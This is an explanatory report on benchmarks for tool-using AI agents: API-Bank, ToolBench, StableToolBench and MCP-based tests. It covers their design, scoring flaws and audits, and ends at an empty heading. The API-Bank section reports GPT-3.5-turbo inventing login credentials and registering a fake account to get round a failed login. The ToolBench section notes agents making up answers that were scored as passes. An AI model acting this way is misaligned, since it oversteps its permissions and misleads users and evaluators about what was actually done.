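# Benchmarks for tool-using AI agents: what ToolBench, API-Bank and their successors measure, and what they leave out of deployment over the Model Context Protocol

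## Tool calls, the Model Context Protocol and the parts of a benchmark

A tool-use benchmark tests how well a language model uses other software. It consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. The tasks are requests that a model cannot meet by writing text alone, such as looking up a price or changing a calendar entry. Two benchmarks from 2023, API-Bank and ToolBench, set the pattern for much of what followed. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how AI applications list and call tools offered by separate servers. Many applications now use it to reach their tools. Researchers have since built benchmarks from MCP servers, and they argue that scores on the older tests poorly predict how well a model will do on such servers. Whether they are right depends partly on what the model sees and does when it uses a tool,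 and what the surrounding software does for it.

### One request through the agent loop

Suppose someone writes to an assistant: book me the Lisbon walking tour on Saturday, or on Sunday if Saturday looks wet. A language model by itself has no forecast for Lisbon and no way into the tour company's booking system. The application around the model supplies both by attaching tool definitions to the request. A tool definition consists of a tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the format of its arguments. One for a forecast tool might look like this:

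```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Daily forecast for a city, up to ten days ahead",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["city", "date"]
  }
}
```

The part under `inputSchema` uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for what a piece of data must contain. Here it requires two strings. The model receives this tool definition, a similar one for a tool called `book_tour`, and the user's message, but not the code behind the tool.

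The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request that names `get_forecast` and gives "Lisbon" and Saturday's date as arguments. Nothing has happened outside the conversation yet. The application reads the call, runs the forecast code, adds the result (rain from mid-morning) to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. The second output is a call to `book_tour` with Sunday's date. The application runs that too and returns a confirmation number. The third output is plain text telling the user that the tour is on Sunday. Because it contains no tool call, the application stops.

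This cycle is the agent loop. An agent is a model running in such a loop, and its trajectory is the sequence of calls, results and messages from the run. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the cycle into five steps, the last of which is either a final response or more tool calls. If there are more tool calls, the cycle repeats as many times as the task needs.

Even on this small task, the model can go wrong in several ways. It has to turn "Saturday" into a date, so it needs to know today's date. It could book Saturday despite the rain, or book without checking. The user may also leave out information the model needs. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a user who asks about the weather without naming a place. Anthropic's Opus models will more often ask for the location, while its Sonnet models may assume New York.

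Tool definitions also make the prompt longer. Anthropic counts their names, descriptions and schemas as input tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for, so the developer of an application with hundreds of tools pays for a lot of text in addition to what the user types.

### The same request over MCP

Someone still has to write the code that connects the assistant to the forecast service and the booking system. Without a shared standard, each application needs its own connector for each service. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), Anthropic said it created the protocol because every new data source required a custom implementation. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-AgentBench*, call this the M×N integration problem, with M agents and N tools. Ten applications and fifty services could need 500 connectors, but if they all follow one protocol, they need only ten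 clients and fifty servers.

An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools through the protocol. In the Lisbon case the forecast company might run one server and the tour company another. The client is the part of the assistant application that talks to them. (The official documentation distinguishes a "host" application from the separate clients it creates, one per server. For benchmarks the distinction rarely matters, and "client" will do for both.)

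The client first sends each server a `tools/list` request. Until July 2026 it had to complete a handshake before doing so, but *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced the handshake's removal, so each request is now self-contained. Each server replies with a list of tool definitions, which have the same main fields as the forecast example above. The application then merges the lists into a single registry for the model (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*).

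The client passes the merged list to the model with little change. In the sample code of *Build an MCP client*, a Model Context Protocol tutorial for developers, the client copies each tool's name, description and input schema from the server's list into a new list, then passes that list to the model as its available tools. The model therefore reads the server's own wording, in the format the model provider uses for any other tool.

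From the model's side the Lisbon request therefore runs as before, and its first output is again a call to `get_forecast`. The client finds the server that offers this tool and sends it a `tools/call` request, which looks like this without the version metadata that every request now carries:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_forecast",
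    "arguments": { "city": "Lisbon", "date": "2027-05-15" }
  }
}
```

The server runs the tool and returns the forecast as text, which the client passes to the model. The client sends the booking call to the other server in the same way. The model never opens a connection or writes a protocol message.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, distinguishes two ways of reporting errors. If a call names a tool that does not exist, the server sends a protocol error, which the client may choose whether to pass to the model. If the tool runs and fails, for example because a date is in the past, the server sends an ordinary result with an error flag. The specification recommends that clients show these results to the model, which can then correct the date and try again.

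The specification leaves many decisions to the client's developer. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, it recommends that clients distinguish them, for example by prefixing each tool's name with an identifier for its server. The name a server gives itself is not a reliable identifier, since two servers may share one. An application connected to many servers can also load tools progressively instead of showing the model all of them at once. Two applications connected to the same servers can therefore give the same model quite different text. An MCP benchmark also needs a client, and the choice of client can affect its results.

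The developer Willison (2026) describes a small working MCP server in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*. The server has three tools, which list databases, return a database's structure and run a read-only query. Willison connected it to a copy of his blog's database and asked Anthropic's Claude what he had recently written about MCP. Claude ran seven queries to answer.

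The protocol has spread quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of its development kits, the code libraries for building clients and servers, in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, compared with a little over 90 million in November 2025. It puts the total since launch at 5 billion downloads and the number of contributors at more than 2,500. These are the lead maintainers' own figures, and downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Tool calls measure use more directly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) puts MCP tool calls by ChatGPT users in August 2026 at 98 times their January level, but that level may have been low, and the foundation is not an independent source because it houses the protocol.

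Agents can also reach software without MCP. According to Willison, interest in MCP spiked through much of 2025, then partly faded once developers saw that an agent with a command line and internet access could do most of the same things more flexibly. He has come back to MCP because its tools are easier to audit and control.

### The five parts of a benchmark

To turn the Lisbon errand into a test, a researcher has to choose the tasks, the tools shown to the model, the system that runs the calls, the limits on the agent and the scoring rule. The code that connects these five parts is called the harness. It does the application's job in the loop by showing the model its tools, running its calls and returning the results. Guo and colleagues' MCP-AgentBench has a clear setting for each part.

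| Part | Setting in MCP-AgentBench |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 600 written queries, 100 in each of six categories |
| Tools shown | Drawn from 188 tools on 33 MCP servers |
| What runs the calls | The actual servers, behind one shared calling interface |
| Limits on the agent | 30 actions per query |
| Scoring rule | A language model compares the final answer with a reference answer |

The six task categories depend on whether a query needs one server or several, and whether it needs a single call, several independent calls, or a sequence in which later calls depend on earlier ones. The Lisbon request would be a sequential task using several servers. A language model drafted the queries and people checked them. Each query contains all the information the agent needs, so the agent never faces one of the difficulties described above, which is noticing that a detail is missing and asking for it.

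The tools shown to the model can make the same task easy or hard. In the given-tools setting, the model sees only the tools it needs, such as `get_forecast` and `book_tour`, so the test covers only whether it can fill in the arguments and put the calls in order. Adding a tool for past weather records introduces a distractor, a plausible tool that the task does not need. With thousands of tools, the agent has to search before it can call anything. Guo and colleagues used a number of tools between these extremes. Most models they considered accepted at most 128 tools at once, so for queries that span several servers, they picked servers at random to keep the total near that number.

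A benchmark can run an agent's calls on a live service, a local copy or a simulation, or it can run nothing and leave the researcher to inspect the text of the call. MCP-AgentBench uses working servers, but only a narrow selection of them. Three people spent seven days cutting 369 candidates down to 33, keeping those that ran reliably, dealt mainly in text and were stateless. A server is stateful if earlier calls change what later calls return. The booking server in the Lisbon example would have been excluded as stateful, because once the last place on Sunday's tour has gone, the next request gets a different answer. Guo and colleagues left out stateful servers because each one has to be reset to the same starting point before every run, or the results are not comparable. The benchmark therefore covers the forecast half of the errand but not the booking.

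A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness's limits can decide results. A cap of 30 actions, counting both tool calls and text replies, will fail an agent that is slow but on the right track. The harness also fixes the form in which the model writes its calls, which can change the score. Guo and colleagues ran several models with the provider's built-in tool calling and again with ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 58.0% of the queries with built-in calling and 49.2% with ReAct, while o3-mini did about equally well with both. The team could not test Google's Gemini models with built-in calling because the models' parser could not handle the format of the servers' tool descriptions.

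The scoring rule produces the headline number, usually a pass rate. For *N* tasks,

pass rate = (number of tasks judged successful) / *N*

and everything depends on "judged successful". Suppose rain is due on Saturday and an agent books Sunday without ever looking at the forecast. A state check, meaning a program that inspects the booking database after the run, would pass it. A rule that compares its calls with a list of correct ones would fail it. Another agent makes no calls and simply writes that the tour is set for Sunday. The state check would catch that, but a model judge, a language model that reads the answer and decides whether it succeeds, might not.

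Guo and colleagues use a model to judge answers and ignore the steps the agent took, because many tasks have more than one good solution. They instruct the judge to treat specific outside data in an answer as conclusive evidence that the agent used a tool, and the absence of such data as a main reason to fail the answer. For questions whose answers change over time, the reference answer records what was correct on the day of annotation. A fixed reference answer therefore works much less well for a weather forecast than for a unit conversion.

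The same model can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next by chance, so engineers at Anthropic run several trials of each task to get steadier results. A pass rate from a single run per task is less precise than it looks when reported to several decimal places.

### Names that are easy to confuse

Two research groups each published a benchmark called ToolBench in 2023. This report discusses the one by Qin and colleagues, which uses public web APIs (services that programs can call over the internet). In 2026 the company Arcade gave the same name to an index that grades MCP servers, not agents, from F to A+. MCP-AgentBench, by Guo and colleagues, is a different benchmark from MCPAgentBench. MCP-Bench tests agents, while MCPBench, without the hyphen, evaluates servers.

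## API-Bank: annotated dialogues over 73 programmed tools

API-Bank is a collection of 314 written dialogues between a user and an assistant. The assistant should call a tool at 753 points in these dialogues, and annotators recorded the correct call for each. The benchmark measures how often a model produces an equivalent call. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) presented *API-Bank* that December at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. They also programmed the benchmark's 73 tools and trained a small model, Lynx, to use tools.

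Some papers give smaller numbers for the same benchmark. An earlier draft of *API-Bank* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2023) had 53 tools, 264 dialogues and 568 calls, and the survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) still describes that version. The hardest part of the test later grew from eight scenarios to 50 dialogues, while the two easier parts kept the same number of dialogues.

### Three abilities

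Li and colleagues first surveyed about 500 users. Their needs differed in how many tools the assistant would have to choose from and how many calls a single request would take. The team used these differences to define three abilities, which later papers often call levels 1 to 3.

The Call part uses the given-tools setting, so the model only has to make the right call with the right arguments. In Retrieve+Call, the model starts with only a search tool, so it has to find the right tool before calling it. In Plan+Retrieve+Call, a one-sentence request takes several calls to different tools, and the model has to find each one. The Lisbon errand would belong here if the assistant had to search for both the forecast tool and the booking tool.

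One sample request from the planning part is to calculate a financial analyst's monthly salary after taxes. The annotated solution has four calls: a search for a salary tool, a call to that tool, a search for a tax tool, and a call to the tax tool with a salary of 100,000. The tax tool returns 70,000, which is almost certainly a yearly figure. No step divides it by twelve, and the reference reply gives the monthly salary as $70,000. The calls are still sensible, and a model that made all four would get full marks for them.

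### Tools that return the same result every time

The 73 tools took 98 person-days to program. They cover everyday matters such as calendars, alarms, health records, smart-home devices and bank accounts, and many read or change a small local database. For tools that would normally rely on outside data, such as web search, Li and colleagues hard-coded the results, so the same lookup returns the same answer in every run. At more than a day of work per tool, building thousands this way would be impractical, and ToolBench took its much larger collection from public web APIs.

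The database tools are stateful, so if the model changes a reminder, a later query in the same dialogue returns the changed version. The draft describes a manager program that gives every dialogue the same starting databases. This kind of reset is easy when the researchers wrote all the tools themselves, but MCP-AgentBench left out stateful servers because resetting them was an obstacle. Some tools also require authentication. Before adding an alarm, the model has to get the user's name and password, exchange them for a token by calling `GetUserToken`, and pass the token to the alarm tool.

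In *MCPVerse*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) count all 73 tools as simulated. They argue that the data formats of such tools look little like those of production systems, so a model can succeed by recognizing superficial patterns. They did not test this by giving a model the same task with a simulated tool and then a real one. But API-Bank's tax tool makes their point plausible, since its only input is a salary, with no country, tax year or filing status, and it returns one number.

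The model finds a tool by sending a few keywords to API Search (`ToolSearcher` in the code). API Search turns the keywords into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and returns the definition of the one tool whose embedding is closest. If that is the wrong tool, the model has to detect the error and search again with different keywords. An agent connected to many MCP servers may face the same problem on a larger scale.

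### How the scoring works

A model's call passes if it makes the same database query or change as the annotated call and returns the same result. Suppose a user who has already logged in asks for an alarm at seven in the morning on 8 May. The prompt states that the year is 2023, and the annotated calls might be:

```
[ToolSearcher(keywords='add alarm')]
[AddAlarm(token='...', time='2023-05-08 07:00:00')]
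```

A model that searches for "alarm clock" instead passes the first step as long as API Search returns `AddAlarm`, because the check for this tool covers only the search result. If the model then calls `AddAlarm` with the time 19:00, the call runs without an error and the tool reports success, but the call fails the test because the new alarm is not the one the user wanted. Li and colleagues wrote a separate check for each tool because an alarm needs an exact time, while a search can work with different keywords.

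Accuracy is the number of correct calls divided by the number of annotated calls. An answer that calls the wrong tool or contains no call fails before anything runs.

The benchmark also scores what the assistant writes to the user after a call, using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's reply and the reference reply. If that sequence has *L* words, the reply *m* and the reference *n*, then precision is *L/m*, recall is *L/n*, and

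ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Word overlap with a reference reply is a poor guide to whether a reply is right. If the reference is "Your alarm is set for 7 am", the wrong reply "Your alarm is set for 7 pm" scores 0.86 because it shares six of the seven words, while the correct reply "Done, I will wake you at seven" shares none and scores zero. The API-Bank draft acknowledges that a reasonable reply may differ from the reference. Later papers mostly report only call accuracy.

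### The 2023 results

The models that Li and colleagues tested are now long out of date, but the results show how the benchmark behaves.

| Model | Call (214 dialogues) | Retrieve+Call (50) | Plan+Retrieve+Call (50) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.66% | 37.04% | 70.00% | 60.24% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 59.40% | 38.52% | 22.00% | 47.16% |
| Lynx-7B | 49.87% | 30.37% | 20.00% | 39.58% |

GPT-4's lead comes almost entirely from the planning part, which has only 50 dialogues. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.70 and *n* = 50, the margin is about 13 points either way, so GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 83%. GPT-3.5-turbo's 22% has a margin of about 11 points, so the two ranges are still far apart. GPT-3.5-turbo and Lynx differ by a single dialogue on this part.

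Surprisingly, GPT-4 did much better on the part meant to be hardest than on Retrieve+Call, and the gap is too large to be chance. The three abilities are ordered by how many things the model has to do, which may not be the order of difficulty. The prompts may also have contributed, since the planning prompt includes a worked example in which a search comes before the call, and the standard prompt for making calls in the other two parts does not.

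Li and colleagues made Lynx by fine-tuning Alpaca, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 1,888 dialogues involving 2,138 tools, which language models had generated. *ToolTurns* (2026) rightly omits these figures from its comparison of benchmark sizes, since they describe training data and not the test. The training tools come from domains such as dental cost estimates and nutrition planning, while the test covers domains such as account management and travel. Lynx therefore had to work from tool definitions it had not trained on, and came within eight points of GPT-3.5-turbo overall.

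### What the models got wrong

About 68% of GPT-4's errors were failures to retrieve the right tool. These failures are partly due to API Search, which returns only the closest match, so a search fails if the right tool ranks second. The same keywords might have been good enough if API Search had returned five candidates.

Some of GPT-4's other mistakes would not count as mistakes today. The prompt allowed one call at a time, and GPT-4 sometimes wrote several at once, which the evaluation recorded as a format error. Current systems let models write several calls at once when the calls do not depend on each other.

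The draft breaks down GPT-3.5-turbo's errors in more detail, using 261 errors from the two easier parts. In 163 of them, the model made no call. It answered from its own knowledge, checked with the user again, or said it was about to make a call and then stopped. Li and colleagues concede that some of these responses would be reasonable in an ordinary conversation, but they marked them wrong because the prompt had told the model to make a call. In another 47 cases, the model called the wrong tool, often by inventing a tool name instead of searching or by skipping the login step. The remaining 51 errors were in the arguments.

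One of the draft's planning tests shows a kind of failure that these categories miss. GPT-3.5-turbo had to add an event to a user's calendar but did not have the user's login details. It made up a username and password, and the login failed. To get past this, it searched for another tool, found one that registers new accounts, and registered the made-up user. It then added the event to the new account's calendar instead of the user's own.

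### What the design fixes in advance

In the two easier parts, the conversation before each call is fixed. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.benchmarks.apibank*, which adapts the original evaluator for an open-source agent library, gives the model the dialogue as the annotators wrote it up to each call, including all earlier calls and their results. If the model fails a search, the next test still includes the correct search result. Mistakes therefore never build up, and the model never has to recover from one, whereas in the agent loop described earlier a bad first call can ruin everything after it.

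The evaluator also tests the model's calls only at points where the annotators made one, so it doesn't penalize a model for calling tools needlessly. The model is prompted to produce a call, and no test case has "no call" as the right answer. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model knows when to call a tool, although the draft presents it that way.

The model also has few tools to choose from. In the Call part of CAMEL-AI's version, it sees only the definitions of the tools used in that dialogue. Lei and colleagues put the maximum at eight tools per task. The Call part, which makes up two thirds of the dialogues, therefore mainly measures whether a model can pick the next tool from a short list and take the right arguments from the conversation.

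### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use API-Bank, mostly to test small open models and new ways of training them. *ToolRL* (2025) used it to evaluate models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out calls and is rewarded for good ones. Later papers on training compare their results with ToolRL's. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave a model credit for a call's arguments only if it had first chosen the right tool. The resulting seven-billion-parameter model scored 72.19% overall on API-Bank, 7.2 points above the best competing method, with the largest gain on the planning part.

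A small model now scores 12 points higher than the GPT-4 of 2023, but the two scores come from different tests. The percentages in *ToolRL* are consistent with 399, 67 and 131 scored calls for the three levels, or 597 in total, and the overall score in *MATCH* is consistent with the same total. The full benchmark has 753. Other papers also change the test. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) leaves out planning and requires an exact match of tool name and arguments. *LifeMem* (2026) also leaves out planning, and gives the agent at most five steps to search for tools and call them. *SPT* (Sun, Li and Cheng, 2026) uses all three levels and, like the original benchmark, checks calls by running them. It also screens its training data for overlap with API-Bank, a sensible precaution because the test has been public since 2023.

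The scoring rule alone can change a result by several points. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) scored the same outputs under both rules. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, got 79.9% with the original checks for each tool and 76.6% when the call had to match exactly.

Their results also suggest that API-Bank no longer separates models well. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 79.4%, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter one. On NESTful, where later calls use the output of earlier ones, the same two models succeeded on 13% and 35% of tasks. *RubricRefine* (2026) found a similarly narrow range among stronger models on API-Bank, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini all scoring between 68% and 74%.

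Papers disagree about what API-Bank tests. *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes it as a test of complex tasks with many steps, yet counts 363 turns that need a single call and only 122 that need more than one. *RubricRefine* treats it as mostly a test of single calls, and uses it for that reason. Its method corrects mistakes in how a program passes data between tools, so it should help on tasks that combine several tools and do little on API-Bank. The method improved results only on the benchmark that combines tools, whereas a gain on both would have suggested that the extra computation was helping in some general way.

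## ToolBench and StableToolBench: thousands of public web APIs

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolBench, a benchmark built on 16,464 endpoints from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers publish web APIs. An endpoint is one function of a web API, such as a seven-day forecast for a city. The collection is more than two hundred times the size of API-Bank's, whose designers programmed their own tools, but outside developers run ToolBench's endpoints and can change or close them without notice. By early 2024, more than half of them failed when called through ToolBench, and another team had rebuilt the benchmark to deal with these failures.

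### Requests written to fit the tools

RapidAPI bundles related endpoints into packages. Qin and colleagues use "tool" to mean a package, although the model calls the endpoints inside it. They started with 10,853 packages containing 53,190 endpoints, called the endpoints, and removed those that did not work, were consistently slow, or returned error messages or raw HTML. This left 3,451 packages and 31% of the endpoints.

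ChatGPT then wrote the requests, starting from the tools. For each batch, the team sampled a few endpoints and gave ChatGPT their documentation and three example requests written by people. ChatGPT had to write ten requests that those endpoints could meet, and list the relevant endpoints for each. The sampling produced three groups of tasks:

| Group | Endpoints come from | Requests |
|---|---|---|
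| I1 | One package | 87,413 |
| I2 | Two to five packages in the same RapidAPI category, such as sports or finance | 84,815 |
| I3 | Two to five packages in the same RapidAPI collection, a narrower grouping | 25,251 |

ToolBench uses categories and collections because packages picked at random rarely have enough in common for one natural request. Some requests are still odd. The prompt for I2 and I3 gives ChatGPT the example of a user who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe, and so asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston for the party. API-Bank's designers, by contrast, surveyed users first.

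The prompt also told ChatGPT to put every necessary detail into the request and to invent details such as addresses and company names. As in MCP-AgentBench, the agent therefore never has to ask for missing information. Some requests may also be impossible to meet because no service recognizes an invented detail.

### A search that can go back

The team wanted a worked solution for each request so that they could train a model on them. They first tried ReAct, which follows a single line of calls. It often failed because one bad call led to others, and even GPT-4 frequently found no solution. They replaced it with a depth-first search over decisions, which they call DFSDT. A simplified version looks like this:

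```
search(history):
    repeat up to k times:
        action = the model's next step, given the history
                 and the steps already tried from this point
        if action is "give answer": return the answer
        if action is "give up":     return failure
        result  = run the call
        outcome = search(history + action + result)
        if outcome is an answer:    return it
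    return failure
```

Suppose a user asks for a walking tour in Lisbon on Saturday and the weather forecast for that day. The model can call three endpoints, `tours_by_city`, `tours_by_location` and `daily_forecast`.

1. The model calls `tours_by_city` with "Lisbon", and the endpoint returns a server error.
2. The model gives up on this branch.
3. The harness goes back to the start, shows the model the call it has already tried, and asks for a different one. The model calls `tours_by_location` with Lisbon's coordinates and gets three tours.
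4. The model calls `daily_forecast` and gets a forecast of rain from mid-morning.
5. The model gives its answer, and the search stops.

In a ReAct run, giving up at step 2 would have ended the attempt.

The search follows one line of calls to its end before trying another, because one working solution is enough. A standard version would generate several possible steps each time and have the model rank them. Qin and colleagues dropped the ranking because the first candidate usually ranked highest. If the model never abandons a line of calls, the search therefore takes no more computation than ReAct.

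When the model does give up, the extra attempts cost money, so the team also repeated ReAct until it had cost as much as the search, and counted a task as passed if any attempt succeeded. ChatGPT passed 35.3% of tasks with one ReAct run, 44.5% with repeated runs and 63.8% with the search. The gap between repeated runs and the search was largest on I3, where repeated runs passed 34.6% of tasks and the search 62.8%.

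The harness can rewind the conversation but can't undo changes that API calls have made elsewhere. If the abandoned branch in the example had booked a tour, the booking would still stand after the search had moved on. The method therefore suits endpoints that only look things up. Many public APIs are like this, and *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) describes readily accessible ones as often limited to simple read-only tools.

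ChatGPT found 126,486 solutions this way. Qin and colleagues used them to fine-tune Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, and called the result ToolLLaMA.

### Pass rate and win rate

ToolBench's evaluation system, ToolEval, uses ChatGPT to judge each run at least four times and takes the majority verdict. Comparing each call with an annotated one, as API-Bank does, would not work here because live data changes and many different sequences of calls can meet the same request.

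Under the published rules, the judge first decides whether the available tools could meet the request. If they could, the agent passes if it fully answers the request, or if it tries all the endpoints, gets nothing useful and reports that it can't help. If they couldn't, the agent passes if it declines or gives up, and fails if it makes up an answer.

A pass therefore doesn't always mean that the user got what they asked for. Giving credit for an honest refusal is reasonable, since otherwise the benchmark would reward agents that invent answers. But it makes the pass rate depend partly on how many endpoints are broken and on whether the judge detects this.

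The win rate compares an agent's run with a run by ChatGPT using ReAct on the same request. A passing run beats a failing one. If both pass or both fail, the judge picks the better run by criteria such as how complete and accurate the answer is. One criterion favours the agent that tried more potentially useful endpoints, even though the extra calls could make a user wait longer. A tie counts as half a win.

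Qin and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators on a sample of runs. The judge agreed with the annotators 87.1% of the time on whether a run passed and 80.3% of the time on which of two runs was better. Human experts often disagreed with each other on the second question, which limits how well any judge could do on win rate.

### The 2023 results

The test set has 1,100 tasks in six groups, some of which use packages or whole categories absent from ToolLLaMA's training data. These are the average pass rates from 2023:

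| Model | ReAct | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0% | 66.7% |
| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5% | 43.1% |
| Claude 2 | 6.8% | 22.6% |

The choice of method mattered as much as the choice of model. ChatGPT with the search passed more tasks than GPT-4 without it, and the search more than doubled ToolLLaMA's score. ToolLLaMA also slightly outscored ChatGPT, whose solutions it had learned from. Vicuna and Alpaca, two open models trained for general conversation, passed no tasks.

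In all these runs, the models were given the endpoints that ChatGPT had been shown when it wrote the request. In one further run, ToolLLaMA worked with five endpoints that a retriever picked from the full collection. The retriever is a small model that matches the text of a request to endpoint documentation. ToolLLaMA's pass rate was 67.3%, slightly higher than with the given endpoints.

Surprisingly, searching through 16,000 endpoints works better than starting with the ones ChatGPT wrote the task about. Qin and colleagues explain that those endpoints are not necessarily the best, because RapidAPI has many near-duplicates, some of which work better.

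The explanation is plausible, but an average difference of 0.6 points on 1,100 tasks could easily be chance, and the effect varied widely between groups of tasks. Retrieved tools raised the pass rate by seven points on I1 tasks whose packages were in the training data, but lowered it by 8.5 points on I2 tasks from categories that were not in that data. The retriever had trained on ToolBench's own requests, so it may have been worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of endpoint.

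### The 2024 audit

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran parts of the benchmark some months later for *StableToolBench*. Several of them had worked on ToolBench, but they are not the team behind MCP-AgentBench. On one group of 200 I1 tasks, the pass rate for ToolLLaMA with the search fell from the original 57.0% to 34.0%, while the rate for ChatGPT with the search hardly changed, going from 54.5% to 53.2%.

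Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each of the 16,464 endpoints, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. The services themselves account for a little over half of the failures. Of all calls, 23% failed for reasons such as a lost connection, a missing page or changed parameters, and 6% failed because the service refused access. About 26% failed because of errors in how ToolBench had processed its local copy of the documentation. They fixed these errors.

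The audit also found a serious problem with the scoring. In the version of ToolEval that the team examined, a task that the judge considered unsolvable counted as a pass whatever the agent had answered. The published rule, which fails an agent for making up an answer, had no effect. The team then ran ChatGPT on the same 200 tasks six times, three times step by step and three times with the search:

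| Run | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, 1 | 23 | 19 | 33.0% |
| Step by step, 2 | 29 | 16 | 31.5% |
| Step by step, 3 | 40 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Search, 1 | 68 | 17 | 50.5% |
| Search, 2 | 59 | 20 | 46.5% |
| Search, 3 | 54 | 22 | 55.0% |

In the first run of each method, the search had a pass rate of 50.5% against 33.0% for the simpler method, yet it solved 17 tasks and the simpler method solved 19. The search's lead comes from the judge calling 68 tasks unsolvable in its run, compared with 23 in the simpler method's. Both methods attempted the same 200 tasks, and whether a task is solvable should not depend on which agent attempted it. Over all six runs, the methods solved almost the same number of tasks, with 59 out of 600 for the search and 55 for the simpler method.

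Three people then labelled a sample of the judge's decisions. The GPT-3.5 judge was right on 65% of questions about whether a task was solvable, 68% of those about whether an answer solved it, and 56% of comparisons between two runs, which is barely better than chance. These results are far below the agreement that Qin and colleagues had reported. The samples for answers and comparisons had only 50 questions each, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is still not enough to reach their 87.1%. The two checks also used different runs, and Qin and colleagues compared final verdicts instead of the separate steps behind them.

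### Cache, real API, simulated API

StableToolBench keeps ToolBench's tools and puts a virtual server between them and the agent. When the agent makes a call, the server first checks a cache of 164,980 stored responses for a call with the same endpoint and arguments. If there is no match, the server tries the real API. If that fails too, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response from the endpoint's documentation and up to five real examples. The server caches the new response, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same answer.

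The cache works best for agents that resemble those already tested. When the team reran the older models, the cache held about 97% of the responses they needed. For newer models it held between 76% and 91%, because they made new calls.

To fix the scoring, the team settled in advance which tasks are solvable. Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2) voted on each of the 1,100 tasks, and 765 remained. GPT-4 Turbo then judges only whether each answer solves its task. With *N* tasks, the new measure is

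solvable pass rate = (solved + 0.5 × unsure) / *N*

The paper lists the scores for solved, unsolved and unsure answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. The last two appear to be swapped, since an unsolved answer would otherwise score higher than an unsure one. The formula above therefore uses 0 for unsolved and 0.5 for unsure.

GPT-4 Turbo is a better judge than GPT-3.5, mainly on comparisons, where it was right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3.5. The solvable pass rate depends only on judging whether an answer solves a task. On that, GPT-4 Turbo was right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5, a difference of three decisions in a sample of 50.

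The repair made scores more stable. When Guo and colleagues switched off half of the working packages, GPT-4 with the search scored 69.9%, almost the same as the 69.7% before. On the original server, switching off packages had lowered scores considerably.

The audit had cast doubt on the search, but it helped again on a fixed set of solvable tasks, raising GPT-3.5's score from 46.6% to 63.0%. ToolLLaMA did not recover in the same way. It had finished two points above ChatGPT in 2023, but now scored 46.6% with the search, 16 points below GPT-3.5. GPT-4 with the search also scored below GPT-3.5, at 58.5%, which is hard to explain if the benchmark measures general skill with tools.

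### What the repair gave up

A simulated response has to be plausible but not necessarily true. Guo and colleagues give the example of a weather query, for which the simulator only needs to produce a reasonable temperature. An agent can therefore solve a task by reporting a temperature that nobody measured. When Guo and colleagues asked three people to compare 70 real responses with simulated ones, the simulated ones more often seemed real, which is good evidence that they are plausible.

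Simulation also removes most failures. The simulator is instructed to leave the error field empty and always return something useful, so an agent that sends a badly formed request may get a helpful reply where a real service would have rejected it. The cache keeps some genuine error messages, but an agent tested on this server will encounter far fewer broken tools than one in ordinary use. The team also removed all 335 tasks that the voting models classed as impossible. ToolEval had tested refusals, though it judged them badly.

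The simulator's prompt contains only the documentation, the examples and the current call, so it leaves out what the agent did earlier. If an agent creates a playlist with one call and lists its playlists with the next, the prompt for the second call doesn't include the new playlist. This is a serious problem when simulating bookings, though it matters little for weather forecasts.

Scores also depend on which model simulates the APIs. Guo and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator, each at two randomness settings. Across the four combinations, a GPT-4 Turbo agent using the search scored between 73.2% and 77.3%. They consider this 4.1-point range acceptable, but papers on new methods often claim improvements no larger than that. OpenAI controls the simulator, so a later team may be unable to run the same version.

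### Trained simulators

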